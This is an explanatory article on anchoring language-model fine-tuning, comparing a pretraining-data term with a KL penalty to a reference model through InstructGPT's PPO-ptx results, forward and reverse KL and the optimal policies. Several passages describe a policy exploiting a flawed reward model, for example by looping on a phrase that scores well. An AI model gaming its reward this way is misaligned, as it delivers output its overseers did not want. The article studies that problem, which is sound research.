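# Pretraining data as an anchor in fine-tuning, compared with a KL penalty to a reference model

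## What an anchor is and what it is meant to preserve

In language model fine-tuning, an anchor is any part of the training objective that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour while it learns something new. Developers use anchors because a model trained on a narrow goal, such as pleasing human raters, tends to lose earlier abilities and habits. A checkpoint anchor penalises the model for diverging from a reference model, a frozen saved copy (a checkpoint). A data anchor rewards the model for assigning high probability to a fixed body of text, usually a sample of the text it first learned from. Replay distillation combines the two by penalising divergence from a saved copy, measured on old or old-style text.

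### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights on a huge body of text so that it gives a high probability to the token that actually follows. They do this by minimising the next-token loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. The result is a base model, which does little but continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example in which the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B receives the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives the right name, then continues with text about executive orders, gambling law and the calendar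 for 2009.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers collect prompts paired with good written responses and train the model on them with the same next-token loss, so that it learns to answer a question rather than just continue the text.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then needs a way to score responses. People compare several responses to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give each response a number. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes a reward model trained so that the difference between two responses' scores represents the log odds that a person prefers one to the other. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes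 high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO).

At this stage researchers call the model a policy, written π(y|x), which is the probability of response y given prompt x. Training is on-policy, meaning the samples come from the current policy, not a fixed dataset. Many recent pipelines add a stage that replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers, for instance in mathematics.

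### Forgetting and the alignment tax

Every training stage changes the same weights. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) explains that when weights that matter for an old task change to suit a new one, the network abruptly loses what it knew. In one experiment, a network learned to classify handwritten digits whose pixels were scrambled by a fixed permutation, then learned the same digits under a different permutation. With plain gradient descent, the network got worse at the first task the longer it trained on the second.

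*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) defines forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on prior data. This definition is convenient because it needs no list of abilities, but it counts every change as a loss, even a desirable one such as no longer producing insults.

The alignment tax is a narrower idea. It is the ability a model loses because developers trained it to follow human preferences. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) used the term more broadly, for the worry that aligned models may be weaker than raw ones. It tested a long prompt that sets up a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. With the prompt, smaller code-trained models did significantly worse on an evaluation, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. The prompt did not change the weights, so the tax on the small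 models did not come from forgetting. An anchor can only help with the part of a tax that comes from changed weights.

RLHF does change the weights, and Ouyang and colleagues found that their models did worse after it than GPT-3, the base model, on two reading-comprehension datasets, a commonsense sentence-completion test and French-to-English translation. They reduced these declines by adding a data anchor to the checkpoint anchor they already had, and called the combination PPO-ptx.

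### KL divergence in two directions

Nearly every anchor rests on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum weights each outcome by its probability under P, so swapping P and Q changes the result. In this field, reverse KL means KL(policy || target), which averages over the policy's distribution, and forward KL means KL(target || policy), which averages over the target's.

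Take a prompt that a saved model answers in prose half the time and in verse half the time. After fine-tuning, the policy answers in prose 99% of the time and in verse 1%. With natural logarithms:

- reverse KL = 0.99 · log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64
- forward KL = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61

If verse now falls to one response in ten thousand, reverse KL rises only slightly, to 0.69, and it can never exceed log 2 (about 0.693), even if the policy stops producing verse entirely. Forward KL rises to 3.91 and has no upper bound.

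When the policy takes up something new, reverse KL is instead the larger of the two. Suppose the saved model answers normally 99% of the time and loops on a phrase 1% of the time, and the policy, having found that looping scores well, does each half the time. Reverse KL is then 1.61 and forward KL is 0.64. Reverse KL penalizes a policy for doing what the saved model rarely does, while forward KL penalizes it for failing to cover what the saved model does. Exploiting a flawed reward is more like this looping example, whereas forgetting is more like the lost verse.

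### The usual penalty and its two purposes

The standard checkpoint anchor is older than large language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) pretrained a network on melodies and kept a fixed copy. They then trained another copy with rewards for following rules of music theory and a penalty on its KL divergence from the fixed copy. Nobody could write down a complete reward for good music, so they wanted the network to retain what it had learned from data and the variety of its output.

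Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, carried the method over to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with a reward model that they trained on human comparisons. They ran reinforcement learning on a modified reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here r is the reward model's score, ρ is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. A response that is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference model loses 2.3β of reward, because the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. The average penalty over the policy's own samples is β times the reverse KL. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, so for some experiments Ziegler and colleagues set a target KL and used a controller that adjusted β by at most 2% per step to bring the KL towards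 the target. According to Lambert in *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies the textbook, practitioners have since gone back to a small fixed β, or to no penalty in many recipes for reasoning models.

Researchers have given two broad reasons for the KL penalty, and the better documented one concerns the reward. A reward model learns from a limited range of responses. Its scores are unreliable outside that range, so a policy that produces such responses can score highly with bad text. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is valid. They also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, since their raters judged only style. When they used an artificial reward for positive sentiment, policies allowed to move further from the reference model earned more reward but wrote less natural text. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning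 to summarize from human feedback*, gave the same reason and added that the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. Ouyang and colleagues mention only over-optimization of the reward model.

The other reason for an anchor is to prevent forgetting. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit and colleagues (2023) rewarded a summariser for claims that follow from the source document. They penalised divergence from what they called the anchor model, so that the policy would not drift into degenerate solutions or forget how to summarise. Summarising is the skill that the training prompts exercise, so preserving it is a much smaller aim than preserving a model's ability to translate while it learns to summarise.

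When the reward is reliable, an anchor may be less necessary for one of these purposes than for the other. A program that checks a numerical answer is much harder to exploit than a learned reward model, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites four papers from 2025 that report better performance with no KL term. Dropping the penalty with such a checker may lead to little extra reward exploitation, but the model could still forget other abilities, which a score on the new task doesn't measure.

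### Older remedies from continual learning

Continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another, had methods for reducing forgetting before RLHF existed. The simplest is rehearsal, or replay, which keeps some old training examples and mixes them into the new training. In *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) found that this simple baseline beat more elaborate methods in the settings they examined.

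The original training data may be lost or private. In 1995 Anthony Robins proposed pseudorehearsal, which feeds random inputs through the old network, records its outputs, and uses the pairs in place of the missing examples. This is easier with a language model, since it can generate text that resembles its own training data. In self-generated replay, developers sample such text from the model before the new training starts, then train on it.

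In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) used no inputs from the old tasks. They passed the new task's images through the old network, recorded its outputs for the old tasks, and trained the changing network to keep reproducing them. Training one network to match another's outputs is called distillation. Buzzega and colleagues stored old inputs, each with the network's raw output scores (logits) from earlier in training, and penalised the squared difference between the old and new logits. They started from a forward KL objective but switched to the squared difference because converting logits to probabilities loses information. A variant also trains on the stored examples' true labels, so it combines a data anchor with replay distillation.

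Kirkpatrick and colleagues anchored the weights rather than the outputs. Their elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty of (λ/2) · F · (θ − θ_old)² for each weight θ, where λ sets how much the old task counts and F, from the Fisher information, estimates how much that weight mattered to the old task. They compare the penalty to a spring that is stiffer for the important weights. On the scrambled digits, penalizing all weights equally protected the old task but left too little room to learn the new one.

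Buzzega and colleagues compared these families on small image-classification benchmarks. Their own method beat the weight penalties by what they called an unbridgeable gap, and Learning without Forgetting did worse on average than those penalties. They suspect that estimates of a weight's importance become outdated as later tasks change the network. The result favours methods that use old inputs over methods that use only new ones. But it comes from small networks that learned separate sets of digits or objects in sequence, a very different setting from a chatbot whose "old task" is most of written language.

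### Four choices behind every anchor

An anchor pulls a model's outputs towards either human text or a saved model. These targets are easy to confuse because the saved model also learned from human text, but it has since been through later stages of training. In InstructGPT, the KL penalty pulled the policy towards a supervised fine-tuned model that answers questions, while the pretraining data pulled it towards predicting web pages.

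The designer also has to choose the contexts in which to measure divergence. A checkpoint anchor normally uses the new training prompts and the policy's responses to them. If those prompts contain no French, the penalty never directly measures divergence on French. Li and Hoiem acknowledged that new-task images may be a poor sample of the old domain, but their method still preserved performance on old tasks well in their experiments.

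Some evidence suggests that a model's distance from the original on new prompts is a fair guide to how much performance it loses on other tasks. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning and found that forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task. Lambert's lecture gives the fit as R² = 0.96. *RL's Razor* also found that on-policy training tends towards solutions close to the original model, which gives some protection against forgetting even without a penalty. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, likewise saw less forgetting under reinforcement learning, but the correlation between KL and lost performance across their models, methods and datasets was only 0.52. Between two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, the one with the larger KL did not always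 forget more. They point out that the evidence for the stronger relation comes mostly from synthetic tasks. Their lower correlation seems safer to assume for large models, and it means that distance on the new prompts leaves much of the forgetting unexplained. Both papers measured forward KL, whereas the usual penalty uses reverse KL.

The direction of divergence follows mostly from where the samples come from. Samples from the policy give reverse KL. Samples from a fixed body of text give forward KL, and a short calculation shows why a data anchor belongs here. Write D for the distribution of the text:

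KL(D || π) = E_D[ log D(x) ] − E_D[ log π(x) ]

E_D is the average over texts x from D. Training cannot change the first term, because the policy does not appear in it. The second term, with its minus sign, is the next-token loss. Minimising the next-token loss on pretraining text is therefore the same as minimising forward KL to the distribution of that text, even though the computation uses no reference model.

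An anchor can be applied through the reward or as a separate loss term. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted the KL penalty from the reward, so the learning algorithm treats it as part of the score for a finished response. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each response against others to the same prompt. The paper put the KL term directly into the loss to keep that scoring simple.

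A KL penalty can fail as an anchor if its gradient is computed incorrectly. Suppose a programmer averages log(π/ρ) over responses sampled from the policy π, where ρ is the reference model, and then differentiates that average. The average is an unbiased estimate of the reverse KL, but its gradient is wrong. The reference model's term drops out because ρ does not depend on the policy's weights, and the remaining term averages to zero over the policy's samples because probabilities sum to one. On average, the penalty then does not pull the policy toward the reference model. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) examines this kind of mismatch and reports that set-ups with unbiased gradients produce better models, both on tasks like the training ones and on others. A data anchor avoids the problem because its text does not depend on the policy, so the ordinary gradient of the loss is correct.

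| Anchor | Target | Contexts | Direction | How it enters | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint anchor | Saved model | New training prompts, with the policy's own responses | Reverse KL | Through the reward, or as a direct loss in GRPO | Ziegler and colleagues |
| Data anchor | Human text | Pretraining documents or another fixed corpus | Forward KL, up to a constant | Direct loss | Pretraining term in Ouyang and colleagues |
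| Replay distillation | Saved model | Old text, or text like it | Forward KL | Direct loss | Marek and colleagues |

Marek and colleagues show that if the saved model wrote the replay text, the next-token loss on that text and the forward KL to the saved model have the same gradient on average. The next-token version is noisier because it treats each sampled token as the only right answer, while the KL version uses the saved model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Researchers who compare pretraining data with a reference model therefore need to state who or what wrote the replay text, because they may be comparing two versions of the same anchor.

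### What counts as broad prior behaviour

Most papers measure benchmark skill, meaning whether the model can still answer reading questions, translate, or solve arithmetic problems after the new training. This measure is concrete, but it is limited to what the benchmarks cover.

Likelihood on general text is a broader measure, since next-token loss on a varied corpus responds to almost any change in the model. However, it is biased toward data anchors, which train on nearly the same quantity. It can also get worse for harmless reasons. For example, an assistant that has become less likely to continue text as a web page will predict web pages less well, though it may understand them just as well.

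Diversity can disappear even when both of those measures look good. With no anchor, the policy that maximises expected reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring responses, even if others score nearly as well. Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat this collapse as a flaw in pure reward maximisation and credit the KL penalty with preventing it. A data anchor preserves variety in the model's predictions of documents, but that variety may not carry over to its answers to users' questions.

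Base models repeat common falsehoods and stereotypes from their training text. Developers may not want to keep these habits, but a good anchor will tend to preserve them along with grammar and geography. Jaques and colleagues gave bias in the data as a reason not to rely on data alone. Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness, toxicity and bias separately from language skills, and found differences that a single measure of "prior behaviour" would have hidden. Compared with GPT-3, truthfulness improved, toxicity fell a little and bias hardly changed, while RLHF lowered scores on some of the language tasks.

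Whether an anchor helps preserve earlier safety training, such as learning to refuse dangerous requests, depends on which stage of training the anchor comes from. Marek and colleagues note that forgetting can affect safety and alignment behaviour as well as task accuracy. Developers add that behaviour after pretraining, so pretraining text contains few examples of it, and an anchor built on that text puts little direct pressure on the policy to keep it. A KL penalty to a reference model saved after the safety stage does apply that pressure, at least on prompts that resemble those in the new training.

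## The InstructGPT experiment

The original case for anchoring with pretraining data rests on two results from Ouyang and colleagues. They trained InstructGPT models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and at all three sizes, anchoring recovered many of the benchmark points lost during reinforcement learning. On the smallest model, they also tried a stronger KL penalty in place of the pretraining data, but it did not recover all the lost points.

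### The objective, term by term

During reinforcement learning, the policy π maximises

objective = E_(x,y)[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) ] + γ · E_d[ log π(d) ]

The first average is taken over prompts x that customers had sent to OpenAI's models and responses y that the current policy writes to them. The score r(x, y) comes from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which was used for policies of every size. Ouyang and colleagues shifted its scores so that responses written by their labelers (the contractors who supplied the human data) averaged zero. When one response scores one point higher than another, the predicted odds that a person prefers it are about 2.7 to 1.

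The rest of the bracket is the checkpoint anchor, with β = 0.02. The logarithm is a sum over tokens, so each token has its own penalty term, while the reward model's score is added only at the end of the response. The penalty is light at this setting. If the policy makes each of a response's 100 tokens 10% more probable than the reference model does, the whole response becomes nearly 14,000 times as probable but loses only 0.19 points. A reward model score that implies odds of 1.2 to 1 in the response's favour is enough to offset that loss.

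The reference model ρ is a frozen copy of the model that reinforcement learning starts from. Ouyang and colleagues made that starting model by fine-tuning GPT-3 for two epochs (passes through the data) on human-written demonstrations, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. The equation labels it "SFT", for supervised fine-tuning, but the supervised model in their results is a different one, trained on the demonstrations for 16 epochs. So even their plain PPO run, which had no data anchor, started from a model that had just trained on some pretraining text.

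The last term is the data anchor, weighted by γ = 27.8. It is the average log probability that the policy gives to documents d, drawn at random from the data used to train GPT-3. It involves no customer prompt, reward model or reference model. Ouyang and colleagues call the method PPO when γ is zero and PPO-ptx when it uses both anchors.

### One update

Training alternates between writing responses and adjusting the weights:

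1. The policy writes one response to each of 512 prompts. The reward model scores the responses, and the program subtracts the KL penalty.
2. A second network, the value function, estimates how much reward to expect at each point in a response. The gap between the reward obtained and this estimate, called the advantage, indicates which tokens turned out better than expected.
3. The program splits the batch at random into eight minibatches of 64 responses and uses each one once.
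4. For each minibatch, it computes the PPO gradient, which makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. PPO stops pushing a token once its probability has moved more than 20% in the favoured direction from its value when the response was written.
5. It then computes the gradient of the log likelihood of some pretraining documents and multiplies it by 27.8. At eight documents per response, an even spread would give 512 documents for each minibatch.
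6. It adds both gradients into the same buffer, and the optimiser changes the weights using the sum.

The full run has 256,000 episodes, each with one prompt and one response. That makes about 500 batches and 4,000 weight updates. The run uses only about 31,000 distinct prompts, so each appears about eight times. The policy also trains on about two million pretraining examples during the run.

OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), accurately describes the added text as "a small fraction" of GPT-3's original data. But fine-tuning used eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement learning episode, which doubled the training time. Training the 175B PPO-ptx model still took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, against 3,640 for GPT-3. The announcement adds that the models available to customers were updated versions trained by a slightly different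 method, so the published settings describe only the research models.

Ouyang and colleagues chose eight pretraining examples per episode as a compromise. With four and the same γ, the next-token loss on pretraining text often rose during training, which means that the anchor was too weak. With 32, preliminary runs received better human ratings, but training took several times as long.

### What γ = 27.8 means

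The data anchor's weight of 27.8 scales a separate gradient, while the checkpoint anchor's weight of 0.02 scales a penalty inside the reward. Because the weights multiply different quantities, their ratio of over a thousand doesn't measure the relative strength of the two anchors.

Ouyang and colleagues also do not state how they normalise the two losses. As written, the pretraining term sums log probabilities over all the tokens in a document. Their models process up to about 2,000 tokens at a time, so a summed loss could be about 2,000 times as large as one averaged over tokens. Multiplied by γ = 27.8, it would probably overwhelm the reward. They more likely averaged over tokens, but that is a guess. The PPO loss is also ambiguous, because it can be averaged over tokens or over responses.

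The InstructGPT paper is a little clearer about how the number of documents was treated. It states that using more pretraining data at a constant γ improves the gradient estimate. This fits an average over documents, in which extra data reduces noise without making the pull stronger. With a sum, using eight times as much data would also make the pull eight times as strong.

Anyone who wants to reuse the value of γ needs the missing details. The optimiser, Adam, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so multiplying both losses by ten would change almost nothing. The anchor's strength depends on the size of the pretraining gradient relative to the PPO gradient, which γ alone does not determine. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), for example, reports a coefficient of 0.5 and about half as much pretraining data as PPO data, but readers cannot tell from the coefficients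 how much weaker that anchor was than InstructGPT's.

### Scores at 175 billion parameters

In the table below, SQuADv2 consists of questions about a paragraph, some of which can't be answered from it. DROP questions require counting, comparing or calculating with facts from a passage. Both use an F1 score, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The translation test uses BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short text, and the score is the percentage correct.

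In the zero-shot version, the model receives no worked examples. In the few-shot version, the prompt includes four extra passages for SQuADv2 and DROP, and 15 examples for the other two. The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows the points PPO-ptx gained over PPO as a share of the points PPO lost relative to GPT-3.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised model | PPO | PPO-ptx | Share of loss regained |
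|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, zero-shot | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | 59.85 | 78% |
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 | 101% |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 | 15% |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 | 74% |
| French to English, zero-shot | 38.92 | 36.90 | 24.16 | 34.28 | 69% |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 | 76% |
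| HellaSwag, zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 | 168% |
| HellaSwag, few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 191% |

The data anchor worked most clearly on few-shot SQuADv2, where PPO lowered the score by almost 18 points and the anchor restored all of them. On translation, it recovered about 70 to 75% of the loss. The translation result is a useful check because Ouyang and colleagues used SQuADv2 and DROP as test datasets when they tuned the method, so those two scores may slightly overstate its benefit.

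Zero-shot DROP is the main exception. PPO-ptx ended 12 points below GPT-3, but the supervised model had already lost nearly that much before any reinforcement learning. The data anchor regained most of the further 2.7 points that separate PPO from the supervised model, and none of the rest. (The division is approximate, since the supervised model in the table isn't the one that PPO started from.)

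The supervised model's lower zero-shot score on DROP is more likely to reflect a change in the form of its replies than a loss of reading ability. Given worked examples, the model scored slightly higher than GPT-3. Demonstrations of helpful answers may have taught it to reply in full sentences, which lowers its F1 score. If the correct answer is "25 to 44" and the model replies "The second largest age group was 25 to 44", the reply is right but gets only about half the possible score. Ouyang and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is correct, fully preserving prior behaviour on this test would mean keeping GPT-3's terse quiz answers, which developers of an assistant may not want.

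The final HellaSwag score was higher than GPT-3's. An anchor that only preserves behaviour should not produce this gain. The additional training on pretraining text may have raised the score directly, because HellaSwag compares the probabilities the model gives to different continuations, which is close to what the data anchor trains.

In the smaller models, the data anchor improved few-shot SQuADv2 scores but not zero-shot ones, a pattern that isn't visible in the 175B scores. The few-shot score rose from 48.11 to 58.33 for the 1.3B model and from 52.34 to 63.78 for the 6B model, about the same as GPT-3 models of those sizes. The zero-shot scores barely changed, from 45.37 to 45.46 and from 47.42 to 47.23, while GPT-3 scored 51.97 and 58.66. A few-shot prompt resembles a web page with a repeated format, and pretraining text gives a model a lot of practice at continuing such pages. An instruction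 followed by one question resembles them less. The data anchor may therefore have preserved the habit of continuing a pattern better than the ability to do the task on request. Translation fits this explanation less well, since the smaller models regained about half of their zero-shot losses there.

PPO raised some scores. At 175B, the zero-shot score for judging whether one sentence follows from another rose from 56.3% to 70.4%, and the score for labelling film reviews as positive or negative rose from 89.8% to 92.0%. The alignment tax in this experiment was limited to particular tests. Most of them either required short answers in a fixed format or tested translation, which customers' mostly English prompts rarely involved.

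### Did labelers notice?

Ouyang and colleagues report that adding pretraining updates caused no large change in which responses labelers preferred, which suggests that the anchor can restore old abilities without cancelling the new training. Labelers preferred the 175B PPO-ptx model's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully written few-shot prompt. On prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3 models, PPO-ptx did slightly worse at the larger sizes.

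The labelers could have missed a small loss in quality, because two labelers agreed only about 73% of the time. These ratings also don't cover some drawbacks. On a benchmark of common falsehoods, the 175B PPO-ptx model gave fewer true answers than the plain PPO model.

### Two sweeps at 1.3 billion parameters

Ouyang and colleagues compared pretraining data with a stronger KL penalty in two sets of runs on the smallest model, varying one coefficient at a time.

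In the γ sweep, the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP recovered once γ reached about 20, though the required strength differed between tasks. The reward on validation prompts (prompts held back from training) fell as γ rose, but human ratings of overall quality, on a scale from 1 to 7, varied little with the exact value. The reward model only predicts human judgments, and it was right about 70% of the time for labelers outside its training group, so some of the lost reward may not have reflected anything people valued. A γ of 27.8 worked well at all three model sizes.

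"Recovered" could refer to zero-shot or few-shot scores. Few-shot seems more likely, because in the published results the finished 1.3B PPO-ptx model almost matched GPT-3 on few-shot SQuADv2 but was 6.5 points behind on the zero-shot version.

For the β sweep, they set γ to zero and raised the KL penalty instead, up to a β of 2.0, a hundred times the default. Performance on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. At a β of 2.0, the 100-token response from the earlier example loses 19 points of reward instead of 0.19, and hardly any improvement in quality could make up for that.

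If the reference model in a sweep of this kind is the supervised starting point, a very strong penalty can at best hold the policy where it started, and supervised training may already have lowered the scores. To address this, Ouyang and colleagues used GPT-3 itself as the reference model in the published sweep. They report similar results with either reference.

The result with GPT-3 is surprising because, if the penalty dominates the reward, the best policy behaves like GPT-3 on the training prompts, and a policy that behaved like GPT-3 everywhere would also have its benchmark scores. Either the policy came close to GPT-3 on customers' prompts but not on reading tests, or training with such a large penalty did not bring it close even on customers' prompts. The published measurements do not include the KL divergence that each run reached, so they cannot show which explanation is correct.

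Other developers have sometimes found the KL penalty more effective. *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes it as sufficient on benchmarks other than code and mathematics when used with that project's reward model.

At its default strength, the data anchor slowed the decline in SQuADv2 and DROP scores but did not stop it. Ouyang and colleagues doubled the training of the 1.3B PPO-ptx model to 512,000 episodes, in three runs with different random seeds. The model's scores on both benchmarks started above GPT-3's and finished slightly below.

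### Pretraining data without the KL penalty

Although the data anchor preserves abilities much better, the model still needed the KL penalty to the reference model to get good ratings. In a test reported in an appendix, Ouyang and colleagues kept the pretraining data in the mix, varied β and asked people to rate the responses. Ratings were poor when β was 0 or 2, and best when it was between about 0.01 and 0.02.

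This is direct evidence against replacing the reference model in this kind of training. The pretraining term rewards the policy for predicting documents and doesn't directly constrain how it answers a customer, so the policy can learn strange answers that the reward model overrates while still predicting web pages well. A small KL penalty acts on those answers. In InstructGPT, the KL penalty seems to have kept responses sensible where the reward model was active, and the pretraining data seems to have protected abilities that the prompts rarely exercised.

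The evidence for the second half of that division is weaker. The results for the test with β at zero include human ratings but no benchmark scores, so they don't show whether pretraining data alone would have preserved reading comprehension and translation. The γ sweep kept the usual KL penalty, so its benchmark comparison is between both anchors together and a KL penalty alone. No published run measures what the data anchor preserves by itself.

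The result also depends on a learned reward model that a policy can exploit. It provides little evidence about training with a program that checks answers, where a KL penalty is less necessary.

### Why the sweeps do not identify the cause

Ouyang and colleagues concluded from the β sweep that the pretraining data distribution is "critical" for fixing the performance losses. Their runs support only the narrower claim that adding their pretraining term to a light KL penalty worked better than a heavy KL penalty alone. The term differs from the penalty in its target, contexts, direction of divergence, method of updating the weights and amount of training. All of these changed together, so the runs don't isolate the effect of the data distribution.

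Using GPT-3 as the reference model makes the targets more alike, since GPT-3 learned to imitate the same kind of text that the data anchor uses. They still differ because human-written text can teach the policy something GPT-3 had not learned, while a penalty for diverging from GPT-3 doesn't train it to improve on that model. The gains on HellaSwag may reflect this difference.

The β sweep seems most likely to have failed because the KL penalty was applied on customers' requests. GPT-3 often did not follow customers' instructions. When the researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it replied with three more writing prompts. A strong KL penalty on such requests pulls the policy back towards the behaviour that RLHF is meant to remove, so a large loss of reward is unsurprising. The data anchor pulls the policy towards GPT-3 only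 on documents, where this conflicts much less with answering customers well. A KL penalty to GPT-3 on the same documents might have worked just as well.

The direction of the KL divergence could also matter. The penalty averages over responses sampled from the policy. If supervised training has already made some of GPT-3's behaviors rare, they rarely appear in those samples, so the penalty does little to restore them. Pretraining documents contain the relevant text whether or not the policy would still generate it.

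The two anchors also affect the weights differently. InstructGPT subtracted the log ratio between the policy and the reference model from the reward. *A Comedy of Estimators* shows that this gives an unbiased gradient for the KL-penalised objective, so InstructGPT avoided the programming error in which the KL term's gradient averages to zero. The gradient can still be noisy because the penalty acts through sampled responses and estimated advantages, and multiplying β by 100 multiplies that noise as well. The pretraining gradient comes directly from the next-token loss, which gives the policy a definite target at every token.

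Training was also more stable with pretraining data. Without it, all runs of the 1.3B and 6B models with a learning rate above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ diverged, while runs with it were less sensitive to the learning rate. Ouyang and colleagues tried several rates and chose their final models by human rating, but they do not list the rates used for those models. The PPO and PPO-ptx models in the table may therefore have been trained at different learning rates, which could affect forgetting on its own.

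The runs also differed in their amount of training. PPO-ptx had eight additional documents for every episode and took twice as long, while the runs with a stronger KL penalty received no extra data or time. The quantity of text clearly had some effect, since the loss on pretraining text often rose with four documents per episode instead of eight.

Separating these causes would require changing one feature at a time. An experimenter could keep the pretraining documents but train the policy to match GPT-3's next-token probabilities, which would change only the target. In a separate run, the experimenter could keep the KL penalty to GPT-3 but have the policy continue pretraining documents instead of answering customers, which would change only the contexts. Ouyang and colleagues report neither experiment.

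## What the mathematics says about each anchor

InstructGPT's runs changed several features of the anchor at once, but a calculation can change one at a time. On a single prompt, a KL penalty is good at suppressing responses that the reference model almost never gives, while a data term is good at preserving responses that appear in the data. The penalty applies to the fine-tuning prompts and the data term to pretraining text, and neither controls behaviour in the other's contexts unless the model's weights link the two.

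The derivations below assume that training can give each response any probability. Real networks are less flexible, which matters most when the two anchors act on different contexts.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Fix one prompt with a finite list of possible responses y. The reference model gives each response a probability ρ(y) and the reward function gives it a score r(y). The policy π maximises

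Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / ρ(y) )

subject to its probabilities summing to 1. Attach a multiplier λ to that constraint and set the derivative for each response to zero:

r(y) − β · log( π(y) / ρ(y) ) − β − λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) times a factor that is the same for every response. Normalising fixes the factor:

π*(y) = ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

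*EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising a model's responses during generation, gives this derivation and notes that the objective is strictly concave, so it has only one optimum. *Retaining by Doing* rewrites the objective as β · log Z − β · KL(π || π*). Reward training with a KL penalty therefore minimises the reverse KL to π*, the reference model's distribution tilted towards high reward.

With a KL penalty of weight β, a response that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward. A rare response can become more likely, but each extra β of reward multiplies its odds only by e, about 2.7. A one-in-a-million response needs about 13.8β more reward to become as likely as a response that the reference model gives nearly every time.

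β determines how strict this requirement is. At InstructGPT's setting of 0.02, the required advantage is only 0.28 points, or human preference odds of about 1.3 to 1. The exact optimum of InstructGPT's objective could therefore be very far from its reference model, but PPO makes a limited number of small updates and may stop well short of that optimum.

### The optimum under a data term

Now replace the penalty with γ · Σ p(y) · log π(y), where p(y) is how often the data continue this same context with y. Setting the derivative to zero gives

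r(y) + γ · p(y) / π(y) = λ, and so π(y) = γ · p(y) / (λ − r(y))

Here λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. It must be larger than the reward of every response in the data.

The first form of the equation is easier to interpret. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026), which studies game-playing programs, describes the same condition as making every action's total score equal, where the total is the reward plus a bonus. The bonus grows as the policy assigns less probability to an action that is likely under the prior. As π(y) approaches zero, the bonus grows without limit, so every response that appears in the data keeps a nonzero probability.

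This formula predates its use with language models. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) derived it for AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, and showed that the program's hand-designed search rule approximates it. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives both optima for language models, with a saved model in place of the data. It also proves upper bounds on how much errors in a reward function learned from n human comparisons can reduce the penalised objective. The bound shrinks like 1/n under reverse KL but only like 1/√n under forward KL. Because these are only upper bounds, they do not prove that forward KL is more sensitive to such errors.

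When the target is a saved model, every response has some probability. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) explicitly assumes this in deriving a general formula for a family of divergences. The assumption fails for a collection of human text, because most possible responses to a given context never occur in it. For such a response the bonus is zero and the condition becomes r(y) ≤ λ, with equality if the policy gives that response any probability. If an unseen response has a high enough reward, λ equals that reward and the response takes all the probability left over from the other responses.

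### An example with three answers

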